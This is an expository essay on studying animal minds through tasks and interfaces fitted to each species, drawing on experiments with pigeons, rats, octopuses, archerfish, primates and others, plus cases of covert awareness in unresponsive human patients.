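# Studying Animal and Alien Minds Through Tasks and Interfaces Designed for Them

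## What does it mean to study a mind through an interface?

Comparative psychologists study how different animals perceive, learn and decide. They cannot interview a pigeon or an octopus, so they give it problems to solve. The experimenter presents lights, doors or shapes, the animal responds, and it either gets food or doesn't. From many such trials, the experimenter tries to work out what the animal has learned.

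Every such experiment combines a *task* and an *interface*, which are easy to confuse. The task is the problem in the abstract, such as finding out which of two options is rewarded, described without mentioning eyes, hands or food. The interface is everything through which one kind of animal meets the task: the signals it receives, the movement that counts as a choice, the time it has, and what follows a right or wrong choice. An animal's score depends on both, so a pigeon that does badly may be a poor learner, or it may see the lights poorly or not be hungry.

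This way of studying minds raises three questions. Can people build a working interface for an animal whose body and senses are very different from their own? If they can, should anyone trust the scores? If the scores are sound, what do they show about the animal's mind?

### One task, three animals

Suppose a subject can choose A or B. Choosing A brings a reward and choosing B does not, but nobody tells the subject which is which. Learning to pick A is a *discrimination*. The reward is a *reinforcer*, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Reinforcers are usually food, but they need not be.

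A subject that guesses will be right half the time, so the *chance level* is 50%. Before the experiment, the experimenter sets a *criterion*, a score far enough above chance for the subject to count as having learned. A common criterion is 16 correct out of 20, which a guessing subject would reach in only about six sessions out of a thousand.

Once the subject reaches the criterion, the experimenter moves the reward from A to B without warning. This is *reversal learning*. At first the subject usually keeps choosing A and gets nothing. If the experimenter keeps swapping, some subjects adjust faster each time, and the best need only one unrewarded choice before they switch. Psychologists like the task because a subject that switches after one mistake has learned something about the problem beyond a habit of choosing A. Experimenters have tried it on many kinds of animals, including monkeys,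 horses, kangaroos, fish, honey bees, cockroaches and spiders (Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues, 2017, *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*).

For a pigeon, the interface is a wall with round keys in it. Soares, Pinto and Machado (2023), in *Giving time a chance in the midsession reversal task*, lit one key red and another green, and varied which colour was on which side. The pigeon's first peck at either key turned both off. A correct choice raised a hopper of grain for two seconds, and a wrong one brought only darkness. One colour was correct for the first 40 trials of each session and the other for the last 40. Training normally continued until the bird chose correctly on at least 80% of trials in each half for three sessions in a row.

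For a rat, the interface can be a T-shaped corridor. In *Rats Lacking the Dopamine Transporter Display Inflexibility in Innate and Learned Behavior*, one arm had food at the end. The rat went up the stem and turned left or right, and a door came down behind it. Each rat made six runs a day, and the criterion was at least five correct runs on two days in a row. In *Learning deficits in rats overexpressing the dopamine transporter*, the experimenters instead flooded the maze with water at 25°C and hid a small platform in one arm. The reward for choosing correctly was standing on the platform for five seconds. The next day they moved it to the opposite arm. Their criterion was five correct choices in a row within 25 trials. A rat choosing at random would meet this criterion nearly a third of the time, so one rat's success proves little, and the useful figure is how many trials whole groups of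 rats need.

Octopuses are the standard example of a capable mind distant from the human one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes in *The Mind of an Octopus* that a common octopus has about 500 million neurons, a number in the range of various mammals, with nearly twice as many in the arms as in the central brain. Its last common ancestor with humans lived some 600 million years ago and was probably a flattened, wormlike creature without much of a brain, so the two lineages evolved their large nervous systems separately.

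Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues gave octopuses the reversal task on a monitor fixed to the outside of the tank. The octopus began each trial sitting on a terracotta flower pot half a metre away. Two black shapes appeared on a grey background, for instance an upright rectangle and a flat one. After two seconds they moved up and down, because movement makes octopuses readier to attack. The octopus then had to swim over and touch one. If it chose correctly, the experimenter moved a black-tipped rod up and down inside a clear feeding tube, then sent a piece of prawn or mussel down the tube. The rod was a *secondary reinforcer*, a signal that works as a reward because the animal has learned that food follows it. If the octopus touched the wrong shape, the screen cleared. Once an octopus had chosen correctly 80% of the time in two sessions, the experimenters swapped which shape was rewarded. Some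 octopuses learned the reversal and others never did.

All three versions offer two options, one of which is rewarded, give one piece of feedback after each choice, and switch the rewarded option without warning. They differ in almost everything else, including pace. Soares and colleagues' pigeons could complete 80 trials in about eight minutes, while the octopuses did 16 to 20 in a day.

The task is not quite the same for each animal, though. The rat only has to choose the correct side, while the pigeon and the octopus have to ignore the side and attend to colour or shape, so they face a distraction that the rat does not. Bublitz, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2021), in *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, offer this as one explanation for why many species do better when the choice is simply left or right.

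In the pigeon version, the swap always comes at the same point in the session. A pigeon could switch colours after its first unrewarded peck, but most seem to rely on timing instead. Soares and colleagues review earlier experiments in which doubling the pause between trials led pigeons to switch at around trial 20, when they should have switched after trial 40. Rats given the same version come close to switching after their first unrewarded choice when they use two levers, but in a T-maze they seem to count trials or track time. So changing the interface can alter how an animal solves a problem, as well as how well it does.

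### The part of the world an animal can meet

The case for fitting the equipment to the animal goes back to the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*. He asked readers to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, containing only what that creature can perceive. He called the contents of the bubble the animal's *Umwelt*, the part of the world it can sense and act on.

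His best-known example is the tick. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig and waits. She is blind and deaf, and finds her way up using her light-sensitive skin. She can smell butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and when the smell reaches her she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed, and climbs back up. She does not taste the blood. Experimenters who offered ticks other fluids behind an artificial membrane found that they would drink anything at the right temperature.

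To give the tick the two-option task, an experimenter would have to make the options out of butyric acid, warmth and perhaps the feel of bare skin, and accept letting go, crawling or piercing as the response. Red and green keys or shapes on a screen would be useless. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, a newer translation of the same book, von Uexküll (1934) calls the animal's environment a piece cut out of its surroundings, and says that the first job of research is to find the signs the animal perceives. This was part of his larger argument against biologists who regarded animals as machines, but an experimenter can take the advice without taking a side in that argument.

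### What makes an interface fair

An animal's umwelt limits which signals can reach it but does not settle what those signals should carry. The clearest account of what they should carry comes from two computer scientists, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), who wanted a single test that anyone could give to people, animals, plants or machines. *On the universality of cognitive tests* treats a test as one task with an unlimited number of possible interfaces. The task must stay exactly the same for every subject, while the tester fits the interface to each one.

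Their condition for a fair interface is that it neither adds information about the task nor hides any. A rat that can smell where the last rat found food has been given part of the answer, so the experimenters using the dry T-maze cleaned its floor with peroxide after each animal. An octopus that can see the experimenter may pick up hints from that person's movements, so the Rostock group behind both octopus studies hung a curtain round the tank. A red key and a green key hide the whole problem from an animal that cannot tell the two colours apart, and it will score 50% however clever it is.

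Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also mention a mathematical version, in which the interface is a bijection. Each state of the task matches exactly one signal and each signal exactly one state, so no information is lost or added. This is not enough, because decoding the signal takes work. They show the same exercise from one of their own tests as a raw string of characters and as a picture. Both contain the same information, and a computer can easily convert one into the other, yet people would typically score far better with the picture. They propose looking for the interface that gives each subject its best score without giving away any of the answer.

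The condition covers only information about the task, which leaves two gaps. One is motivation. In the 2021 octopus experiments, the screen dimmed after a wrong choice, and two animals failed to learn in 40 sessions. When the experimenters began dipping a black rod into the water after each mistake, the same two learned within seven sessions. Logically, the rod gave the animals no information beyond what the dimmed screen and the missing food already provided, but it made a great difference to their learning.

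The other gap is the task itself, which may be a poor test even when the interface presents it faithfully. When colleagues of Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave a prototype of the pair's universal test to humans and some simple learning programs, each through a suitable interface, the humans did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype failed to measure intelligence properly, which seems right.

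### Minds that went unnoticed

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo open their paper with the cases of Stephen Hawking, Kate Allatt and Scott Routley. Hawking had lost his speech, so a conventional intelligence test would have measured his intelligence very poorly. Allatt had locked-in syndrome, which left her conscious but almost wholly paralysed, and the people around her thought she was in a vegetative state until someone noticed that she could spell out words by blinking. Routley could not even blink on command, and doctors had believed for more than a decade that he was vegetative. Researchers then put him in a brain scanner and asked him to imagine one activity for "yes" and another for "no". According to the BBC's *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'*, he used this method to tell them he was not in pain.

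A case from Belgium shows how much studying a mind through an interface can depend on patient trial and error. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville et al., 2018) describes a man injured in a car crash in 1992. Six weeks after the crash, a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand when asked, but nobody changed his diagnosis. Twenty years later, his roommate's family had the impression that he was conscious, and at their prompting he went to a specialist team, who examined him seven times in one week. They tried a raised thumb, a buzzer, and cards reading YES and NO. Holding the cards one above the other and watching which one he looked at worked best. He knew his own name and his roommate's, but even with this method he answered reliably in only two of the seven examinations.

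*Can she hear me?* estimates that up to one in four clinically unresponsive patients may follow commands in their brain activity alone. Some of the methods for finding such patients are unreliable, however. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published methods for detecting hidden command-following on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from patients who had been given no command. Seven performed tolerably. The other three falsely detected command-following in 14% to 23% of ordinary hospital patients, and one of these did so in 27% of people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Repeated testing produced more false positives. With one method, the share of patients who tested positive at least once rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven. Anyone who tries one interface after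 another until something works runs the same risk, whether they are studying patients or octopuses.

Animals are also harder to study this way than human patients. Routley and the Belgian patient already understood speech, so once their doctors had a channel, they could explain the code and ask questions. Nobody can explain the rules to an octopus, so it has to discover from the apparatus and the results of its choices that there is a problem to solve.

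## How do experimenters find out what an animal can sense and how it can answer?

An animal's score on a task depends on the interface as well as on its mind, so experimenters need to know what the animal can sense and do before they build the apparatus.

People tend to use themselves as the reference for both questions. *Through an animal's eye* (Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from research on bees. Experimenters often put a drop of bitter quinine solution on the wrong option and sugar water on the right one, assuming that bees cannot tell them apart by sight. But quinine absorbs ultraviolet light, which bees can see, so the quinine drop may look tinted and reveal the right option. None of 22 recent papers that used quinine in visual learning tasks mentioned this. The tint may not matter much, since bees in control experiments did not learn to avoid targets marked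 by quinine, though the background in those experiments may have hidden it.

### Measuring a threshold

Besides whether an animal can see, the experimenter needs to know how fine a detail, how faint a contrast and how fast a change it can see. The usual method is to train the animal on a discrimination it finds easy, then shrink the difference between the two options until its choices fall to chance. The smallest difference it can still use is its *threshold*.

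In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues tested how fast a lamp must flicker to look steady to small wild birds. They showed each blue tit two lamps, one flickering 50 times a second (50 Hz) and the other more than 2,000 times a second, which looks steady to any bird. A bird that chose the steady lamp found a piece of peanut in a hole below it. The peanut was in full view at first, and over four steps the experimenters hid it under a paper cover that the bird had to lift. Once the bird was choosing the steady lamp four times out of five, they raised the slower lamp to 80, 100 and then 120 Hz. When the bird failed, they returned to the last speed at which it had succeeded and raised the speed again in steps of 10, then 5, then 1 Hz.

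At the best brightness, three blue tits could see flicker up to 130 Hz on average, and eight pied flycatchers up to 138 Hz. Humans stop seeing flicker between 50 and 100 Hz. Requiring four correct choices out of five is lenient, since a bird that was only guessing would pass nearly one time in five. But the three blue tits' limits were within about two hertz of each other, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

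The experimenters had wanted to reward some of the blue tits for choosing the flickering lamp. The birds were so reluctant to go near it that the experimenters couldn't train them to do so in the time available, and instead rewarded all of them for choosing the steady lamp. A strong like or dislike that an animal already has can look like a failure to learn, so it is worth finding out how the animal responds to the stimuli before rewarding it for choosing any of them.

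A threshold also depends on how it is measured. Delius, Delius and Lee (2017), in *Symmetry recognition by pigeons*, found that pigeons could detect flicker up to about 73 Hz in green light but only 52 Hz in blue. Three humans tested with the same lights could detect it up to 44 and 25 Hz, respectively. The pigeons' scores fell gradually over a range of 30 to 40 Hz, and the experimenters set the threshold at the flicker rate where 75% of choices were correct. A different cutoff would have given a different threshold. Published figures for pigeons range from 60 to 145 Hz, according to *The influence of motion quality on responses towards video playback stimuli*.

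Training takes a long time, so some experimenters instead use a reaction that the animal gives without it. When an octopus focuses on something, the skin around its eye darkens for a moment. Nahmad-Rohen and Vorobyev (2020), in *Spatial Contrast Sensitivity to Polarization and Luminance in Octopus*, showed octopuses striped patterns and used a camera to watch for this darkening. A program lowered the contrast of the stripes each time the octopus responded and raised it each time it didn't, which kept the contrast near the lowest level that drew a response. But an octopus may see the stripes and not react. Two octopuses gave no response to about 31% of presentations even at full contrast. Nahmad-Rohen and Vorobyev included that figure in their calculations, and they say they measured the contrast needed to catch an octopus's attention, which may be higher than the lowest contrast it can detect.

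### When the equipment sends the wrong signal

Light is *polarised* when most of its waves vibrate in the same plane. Humans barely notice polarisation. Octopuses have a single visual pigment and so probably can't see colour, but they have two sets of light receptors at right angles to each other and can tell one angle of polarisation from another.

The flat screens in most laboratories make their pictures out of polarised light, as Foster, Temple and colleagues (2018) explain in *Polarisation vision*. In a common type of liquid crystal display (LCD), a filter at the back lets through only light vibrating at one angle. The liquid crystal then turns that angle by up to 90 degrees, by a different amount at each pixel. A second filter at the front lets the turned light through and blocks the rest, making some pixels bright and others dark. All the light leaving the screen is therefore strongly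 polarised in one direction, whereas light in natural scenes is usually half polarised at most. An octopus, which can see polarisation, can still make out the shapes on the screen, but their light is polarised in a way that light from a crab or a rock is not.

Researchers have put this nuisance to use. If they remove the screen's front filter, all the pixels look equally bright and differ only in the angle at which their light is polarised, so a person sees a blank panel where an octopus sees a picture. Temple, How and colleagues (2021), in *Thresholds of polarization vision in octopuses*, used such a screen to show ten octopuses a circle that suddenly expanded, as if something were rushing at them. The octopuses changed colour or moved. The experimenters then brought the circle's angle closer to the background's until the reactions stopped, occasionally showing an obvious circle to check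 that the animal was still paying attention. When the light was strongly polarised, the octopuses reacted to a median difference of only 1.3 degrees.

Flicker causes trouble for birds. In 1985 Juan Delius and a colleague trained eight pigeons to peck the odd one out of twelve small patterns on a computer monitor, and the birds did modestly well. The experimenters then made the odd pattern symmetrical and the other eleven asymmetrical and all different, or the other way round. After 20 sessions the pigeons chose correctly 9% of the time, against a chance level of 8.3%. The experimenters concluded that the task was too complex for pigeons and gave up.

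Years later Delius looked at the equipment again. The monitor redrew its picture 30 times a second, far below the rate at which a pigeon stops seeing flicker. Under a magnifying lens, the supposedly symmetrical shapes also had a light line down one edge and a dark line down the other, because the beam that drew them always swept from left to right. Pigeons inspect patterns from a few centimetres away, and they could evidently see this flaw, since four of them learned to tell a square drawn left to right from the same square drawn right to left.

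When Delius and colleagues used projected slides, three pigeons trained to peck symmetrical patterns preferred new symmetrical patterns in 66 of 84 tests. This doesn't quite prove that the monitor caused the earlier poor results, because the new version offered two patterns at a time instead of twelve, which is a much easier choice. Better evidence comes from four pigeons that had learned to tell steadily lit patterns apart. When the experimenters made the lights flicker at 30 Hz, the birds' scores dropped almost to chance, and after five more sessions they had recovered only to nearly 70%.

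Sources disagree about whether newer screens flicker for animals. Brebner and colleagues warn that a standard 60 Hz monitor flashes for many animals, and that even a 144 Hz gaming monitor would flash for a honeybee, whose eyes follow flicker up to 200 Hz. *The influence of motion quality* says that LCDs should not flicker at all, because the light behind them is constant. Some screens probably flicker and some don't, so it is sensible to measure the one in use.

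Removing the flicker may not be enough either. *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* describes a laboratory that had done all its earlier video training of parrots on an older kind of monitor and suspected that the flicker had kept the birds from learning spoken labels. The experimenters repeated one of the earlier procedures with two parrots, Griffin and Arthur, on an LCD fast enough for a parrot's eyes, but the birds made almost no attempt at the new labels. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* describes a more careful method. The experimenters showed their videos at 120 Hz, and they also taught the jays something with real objects and checked whether the birds applied it to the same objects on the screen, which can reveal faults that nobody has thought of.

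### Octopuses choosing between sight and taste

Even a perfect picture may be the wrong kind of signal for an animal that relies on another sense. Octopuses have large eyes, and most experimenters have tested them with things to look at, but they also taste whatever they touch, using chemical receptors that cover their suckers. *Sensorial Hierarchy in Octopus vulgaris's Food Choice* (Maselli, Al-Soudy and colleagues, 2020) investigated which sense an octopus relies on when it chooses food.

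Experimenters first offered four octopuses anchovy, clam and mussel together, once a day for a week. The octopuses touched each food first about equally often, but they usually ate the anchovy first. The experimenters then put the foods in separate screw-top jars and varied what the octopuses could sense from outside. Clear jars let them see the food, and holes in the lid let them taste it. Each octopus had five days with each kind of jar. The experimenters recorded which jar it opened first and how long it took from first touching a jar to starting to open one.

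| Jar | What the octopus could use | Anchovy jar opened first (median) | Time to choose (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, holes in lid | Sight and taste | 100% | 31 seconds |
| Clear, sealed | Sight | 50% | 395 seconds |
| Opaque, holes in lid | Taste | 100% | 25 seconds |
| Opaque, holes in lid, photo of a different food outside | Taste, with misleading sight | 100% | 23 seconds |
| Opaque, sealed | Neither | 0% | 1,932 seconds |

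Maselli and colleagues conclude that octopuses use both senses but give priority to taste. The choices fit that conclusion, though with four animals, the difference in time between the clear sealed jars and the clear pierced ones was not statistically significant. Timing also started at first touch, when taste becomes available, so the measure somewhat favours taste. The photograph is misleading only if an octopus can recognise a clam in a colour print, which nobody had tested.

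Still, anyone who builds a puzzle box for an octopus should take the result seriously. The octopus may ignore the visual clues it is supposed to use if the taste of the food leaks out, and it may take a long time over a task that looks easy to us if the box is sealed.

### An answer the animal already has

The second half of the specification is the response. Brebner and colleagues advise choosing a movement that the animal makes naturally. The archerfish shows how well this can work. It hunts by shooting jets of water at insects above the surface to knock them in, and if a screen is placed above its tank, it can shoot at pictures. *Magnitude integration in the Archerfish* compares this to a person pressing a key in a psychology experiment. The shot is easy to see and shows which option the fish chose. Newport, Wallis and Siebeck (2014), in *Concept learning and the use of three common psychophysical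 paradigms*, had already tried it in three standard kinds of visual test: choosing between options, matching a sample and finding the odd one out.

In *Discrimination of human faces by archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)*, Newport, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether recognising human faces requires a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Fish lack a neocortex, and archerfish have never needed to recognise human faces. Archerfish see far less detail than people do, resolving about 3 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of their view, against about 72 for a human. But their vision is more than ten times as fine as a honeybee's, which is enough to see a face on a monitor.

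Four fish that already knew how to spit at a screen saw two women's faces side by side. Hitting one face earned a food pellet, and hitting the other ended the trial. Each session had 21 to 31 trials, and the criterion was at least 71% correct in two consecutive sessions. Two fish met it in two and three sessions, and the other two needed 12 and 14.

The fish then took a *transfer test*, which uses new stimuli to see how far the learning extends. After some practice with eight new faces, they saw the old unrewarded face paired with each of 44 faces they had never seen, and had to spit at the new one. The experimenters built the test around the unrewarded face because earlier work had suggested that archerfish learn what to avoid more firmly than what to choose. The fish averaged 65% correct in the first round of 44 faces. The two fish that went on to a fourth round averaged 82% in that round.

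The heads in these pictures differed in shape, colour and brightness, so a fish might have recognised a face by a simple cue, such as a darker cheek. For a second experiment, Newport and colleagues made 18 new faces grey, matched their average brightness and put the same oval mask over each. Four new fish learned their first pair in 7 to 17 sessions. With the 18 new faces, they scored 74% in the first round and 86% in the fourth.

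The fish scored well above chance in the first round, which matters most because by later rounds they had already earned pellets for hitting the "new" faces. But the old face appeared in every trial, so a fish needed only to recognise that face and hit the other, which is much easier than telling 44 people apart. Newport and colleagues suspect that different fish relied on different features. All the faces also looked straight ahead. Later experimenters made the task harder, and *Recognition of natural objects in the archerfish* reports that three fish could pick out a particular spider from angles they had not seen before, at varying sizes and contrasts.

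Even when an experiment uses a natural response, such as spitting in archerfish, the animal's appetite can limit the number of rewarded trials per day. *Symbol-value association and discrimination in the archerfish* estimates that a fish is full after about 100 pellets a day.

### Stations that animals visit when they like

Touching a screen is the obvious way for a monkey to respond, but getting the monkey to the screen is harder. In traditional brain research, staff move a monkey from its cage to a special chair in another room, away from its companions. *Home-Cage Training for Non-Human Primates* (Ceccarelli, Londei and colleagues, 2025) argues that the stress of this can itself lower scores on tests of memory and decision-making. It reviews the alternative of attaching the screen to the place where the animals live. In many such systems, a computer also runs the training, giving each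 animal a harder step when it does well and an easier one when it struggles.

At the primate centre at Rousset in southern France, a group of Guinea baboons has free access to 14 touchscreen stations. Each baboon has a microchip in each arm, so a station can identify it and resume where it left off. In *The Lifetime of Sequential Memory Traces in the Absence of Language*, Ordonez Magro, Pinto Arata and colleagues (2025) used the stations to study how baboons learn sequences. A red circle appeared at three of nine places on the screen, one after another, and the baboon had to touch it each time to get grains of wheat. The baboons got faster on sequences that were repeated among random ones, even when six random sequences came between repetitions.

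The full programme was 14,000 trials per baboon, which would take about two years at the pace of the Rostock octopuses. Of the 25 baboons tested, 12 finished, with an accuracy of about 97%. The analysis left out the other 13. This is a drawback of letting animals come and go, since those that keep coming may be quicker or more persistent than the rest.

With this many trials, the experimenters could also correct for the fact that some movements across the screen take longer than others, whatever the animal knows. Ordonez Magro and colleagues used data from 13 baboons touching random sequences to calculate the average time for each possible movement between two places. They then chose repeated sequences whose two movements should take about equally long, because otherwise a slow reach could have been mistaken for slow learning.

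Marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys, can use a similar system. Harkins, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Scopolamine induced learning deficit in marmosets*, fixed a touchscreen box to the home cage and left its door open for two hours a day. They trained the animals to touch the screen by *shaping*, which means rewarding actions that come closer and closer to the desired one. At first a blue rectangle filled the screen, and touching it anywhere earned banana milkshake. Over six days they shrank the rectangle to a small square in the middle. Then each marmoset had to choose between two patterns. The eight animals averaged 106 trials a session and reached 84% correct by the third day. They tended to swipe sideways at the patterns, which could cause errors on a screen with small, closely spaced targets.

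Fish that can't aim a jet of water as archerfish do can answer by swimming to a particular place. *GoFish* (Ajuwon, Cruz and Monteiro, 2024) describes an automated tank in which a camera tracks a goldfish from above. The fish starts a trial by swimming into one zone and answers by swimming into one of two others, where a dispenser can drop a pellet. Goldfish in this tank have learned to choose by place and by colour, and to switch sides when the experimenters moved the reward.

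### How long the animal gets

Every interface also sets how long the signal stays available, called *exposure time*, and how long the animal has to produce an answer, called *working time*. Experimenters often choose times that feel comfortable to a person or suit the species they know best, which can make a capable animal look incapable.

The Rousset stations counted a baboon's touch as an error if it took more than five seconds, which was plainly enough time for baboons. Marmosets took 12 seconds on average to choose in their first session and 2 seconds by the tenth, so under the baboons' rule many of their early choices would have counted as mistakes. Part of those 12 seconds wasn't spent deciding, since the marmosets often wandered back to the home cage mid-trial. The octopuses with the clear sealed jars took a median of six and a half minutes to start opening one. With a five-minute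 limit, at least half of those trials would have counted as failures, though every octopus could open the jars.

An animal's vision can also be too fast for a test. Boström and colleagues plotted the paths of two flies as a human eye would sample them, at 40 pictures a second, and as a flycatcher's would, at 120. The flycatcher gets nearly three times as many points along each path. A video made for people may look like a series of still images to such a bird, so if it ignores a moving insect on the screen, that is weak evidence that it can't follow one. A test can also last longer than the animal's attention. Brebner and colleagues cite work in which dogs learned to watch a screen for up to ten seconds, so a dog that fails a test based on a one-minute film may have missed most of the film.

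The gap between trials also matters. Temple and colleagues showed their expanding circle only once every two to five minutes, because they had found that octopuses kept reacting strongly for hours at that pace. At the marmosets' pace of nearly one trial a minute, the octopuses might have stopped reacting, and the experimenters could have mistaken their loss of interest for an inability to see the circle. Nobody can work out the right pace from an animal's anatomy. Nahmad-Rohen and Vorobyev say they did not know the best speed at which to alternate their stripes, and settled on two changes a second because the octopuses responded reliably. The safest approach is probably to treat time like any other threshold and vary the limits until giving the animal more or less time no longer improves its score.

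## What counts as feedback for an animal?

Feedback is harder to specify than a stimulus such as a light, which an experimenter can measure with a meter and then check with a threshold test to find out whether the animal sees it. For feedback to work, the animal has to want the reward, receive it soon enough, and connect it to the right action out of everything it was doing at the time. If any of these fails, the animal may score near chance, and the experimenter can't tell from the score alone which one failed.

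Access to water can be a reward for a prawn. *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)* (Campbell and Lee, 2025) describes an old experiment in which prawns chose between a black and a white arm of a Y-shaped maze. The reward for a correct choice was getting into a tank of water. For half the prawns, a wrong choice also meant time in a dry container. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time.

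If a reinforcer is defined by its effect on behaviour, then "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Paul Meehl (1950) discussed this worry and a reply by another psychologist, Ernest Hilgard, that the definition isn't circular if the rewarding states can be specified without looking at their effect on learning. In practice, an experimenter can show that food strengthens one act, such as pressing a lever, and then predict that it will strengthen another, such as turning left. This prediction could fail, so it isn't true by definition, but the experimenter is assuming that a consequence that works in one situation will work in others.

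Many psychologists in the 1950s assumed that an animal could learn to perform almost any act it was capable of in response to any stimulus it could perceive. Gregory Kimble made this claim in 1956, in a passage quoted in a Macmillan psychology textbook. Two pieces of work in the following decade made it very hard to believe.

### Rats that blame the taste

The first began when John Garcia and his colleagues were studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. They found few effects, but the rats drank less in the radiation chamber. The bottles there were plastic and those in the home cages were glass, so Garcia suspected the rats were reacting to the taste of the water.

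In Garcia and Koelling (1966), *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, thirsty rats licked a spout that delivered water sweetened with saccharin, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some rats sick, while other rats got an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds, the experimenters tested the taste and the light-and-noise signal separately. The rats that had been made sick avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

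The result is convincing because the pattern reversed between the two groups. Both groups should have avoided the taste if it were simply easier to notice, and the sick rats should have avoided every cue more than the shocked rats did if sickness were simply a stronger punishment than shock.

Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper, and that one reviewer objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a reinforcer. A stronger objection is that the experiment had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Shock may make a rat nervous of lights and noises for a while, and sickness may make it wary of tastes, without the rat having learned any association.

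Domjan and his student Van Miller found that shock and illness can make rats warier of new stimuli, but that this wears off. Shocked rats were warier of lights and noises immediately after the shock, but not five minutes later. Rats made sick by an injection were wary of a new taste 35 minutes afterward, but not after six hours. Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment in which this temporary wariness couldn't affect the comparison. Each rat had one trial, in which licking produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by shock, lithium or a harmless injection of salt solution. The next day, the shocked rats got lithium and the lithium rats were shocked. Both groups had then experienced shock and lithium, and differed only in which had followed the cue.

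Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided light that had come before shock and saccharin that had come before sickness, but they showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings. That seems to settle the objection, though under different conditions rats can learn to avoid a taste that comes before shock. Garcia noticed that these rats behave differently from rats that got sick after a taste. A rat that has been sick gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor when it meets the flavour again, whereas a rat that has been shocked treats the flavour as a warning. Measuring only how much the rats drink may not reveal this difference.

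Other species have other biases. Bobwhite quail will avoid dyed water if they fall ill half an hour after drinking it, and colour is an even better cue for them than taste. When Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003) tested four species of bat, the three with varied diets readily learned to avoid a flavour that came before sickness, but the common vampire bat did not. Their explanation is roughly that an animal that drinks only blood has little use for learning which foods are poisonous. This is plausible, but it rests on a single species with such a narrow diet.

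### Raccoons that wouldn't let go of the money

The second piece of work came from Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for training rats and pigeons with carefully timed rewards, and then set up a company that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species by the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), which is about the animals whose training went wrong.

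The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but was slow to let go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before finally dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands asked for two coins at a time, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. The rubbing got worse over time, though it earned the raccoon nothing, and the Brelands gave up on the act.

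Pigs carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each helping of food. At first they did this quickly and neatly. After some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin repeatedly, push it along the ground with its snout and toss it in the air. The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, so they made them hungrier, but the pigs kept doing it. In the end, a pig took ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and one pig was so slow that it didn't earn enough to eat.

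The Brelands noticed that in each case the animal had started doing what its species does with food. Pigs root, and raccoons rub and rinse their prey. They called this *instinctive drift*. When a trained act resembles an instinctive way of getting food, the animal drifts from the trained act towards the instinctive one, even if this delays or prevents the reward. They blamed three of psychologists' unstated assumptions: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter much, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally easily.

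The paper is weaker evidence than the rat experiments because it is a set of stories, with few counts and no control groups. Its explanation is also open to argument. Because the coins repeatedly came before food, they may have become signals for food, and the animals may have begun to treat them like food. On that account, ordinary learning produced the misbehaviour, though instinct still determined its form. Under either explanation, rewarding neat deliveries with food failed even though the animals were hungry, healthy and able to make them.

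Some of the Brelands' former colleagues took the paper badly. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland Bailey recalls that critics thought the couple were abandoning the field, and that Skinner thought so too at first. They weren't, and the paper says that conditioning techniques still work, but they had given up the idea that any signal, movement or reward will work as well as another. According to Domjan, it was well established within about a decade that biology limits what an animal can learn. An experimenter can therefore choose a signal the animal sees well, a movement it makes easily and a reward it likes, and still find that the three don't work together.

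### Getting the reward there in time

If a pigeon pecks the correct key and the grain takes five seconds to arrive, the pigeon may turn round, preen or peck at the floor in the meantime. The grain then follows whichever of these the pigeon did last. A longer delay leaves time for more of these acts, any of which the grain may reinforce instead of the correct peck.

A secondary reinforcer, like the rod that the Rostock octopuses saw before their food, bridges the delay between the correct act and the food. The trainer first makes a sound and gives food, repeatedly, until the animal turns and heads for the food as soon as it hears the sound. From then on, the trainer can make the sound at the exact moment of the correct act and deliver the food later. Skinner did this with the noise of the pigeon's food dispenser, which was useful because it could follow a response instantly, as he explained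 in an extract from *Cumulative Record* published by the B. F. Skinner Foundation. For other animals, he suggested a rap on a table or a toy clicker.

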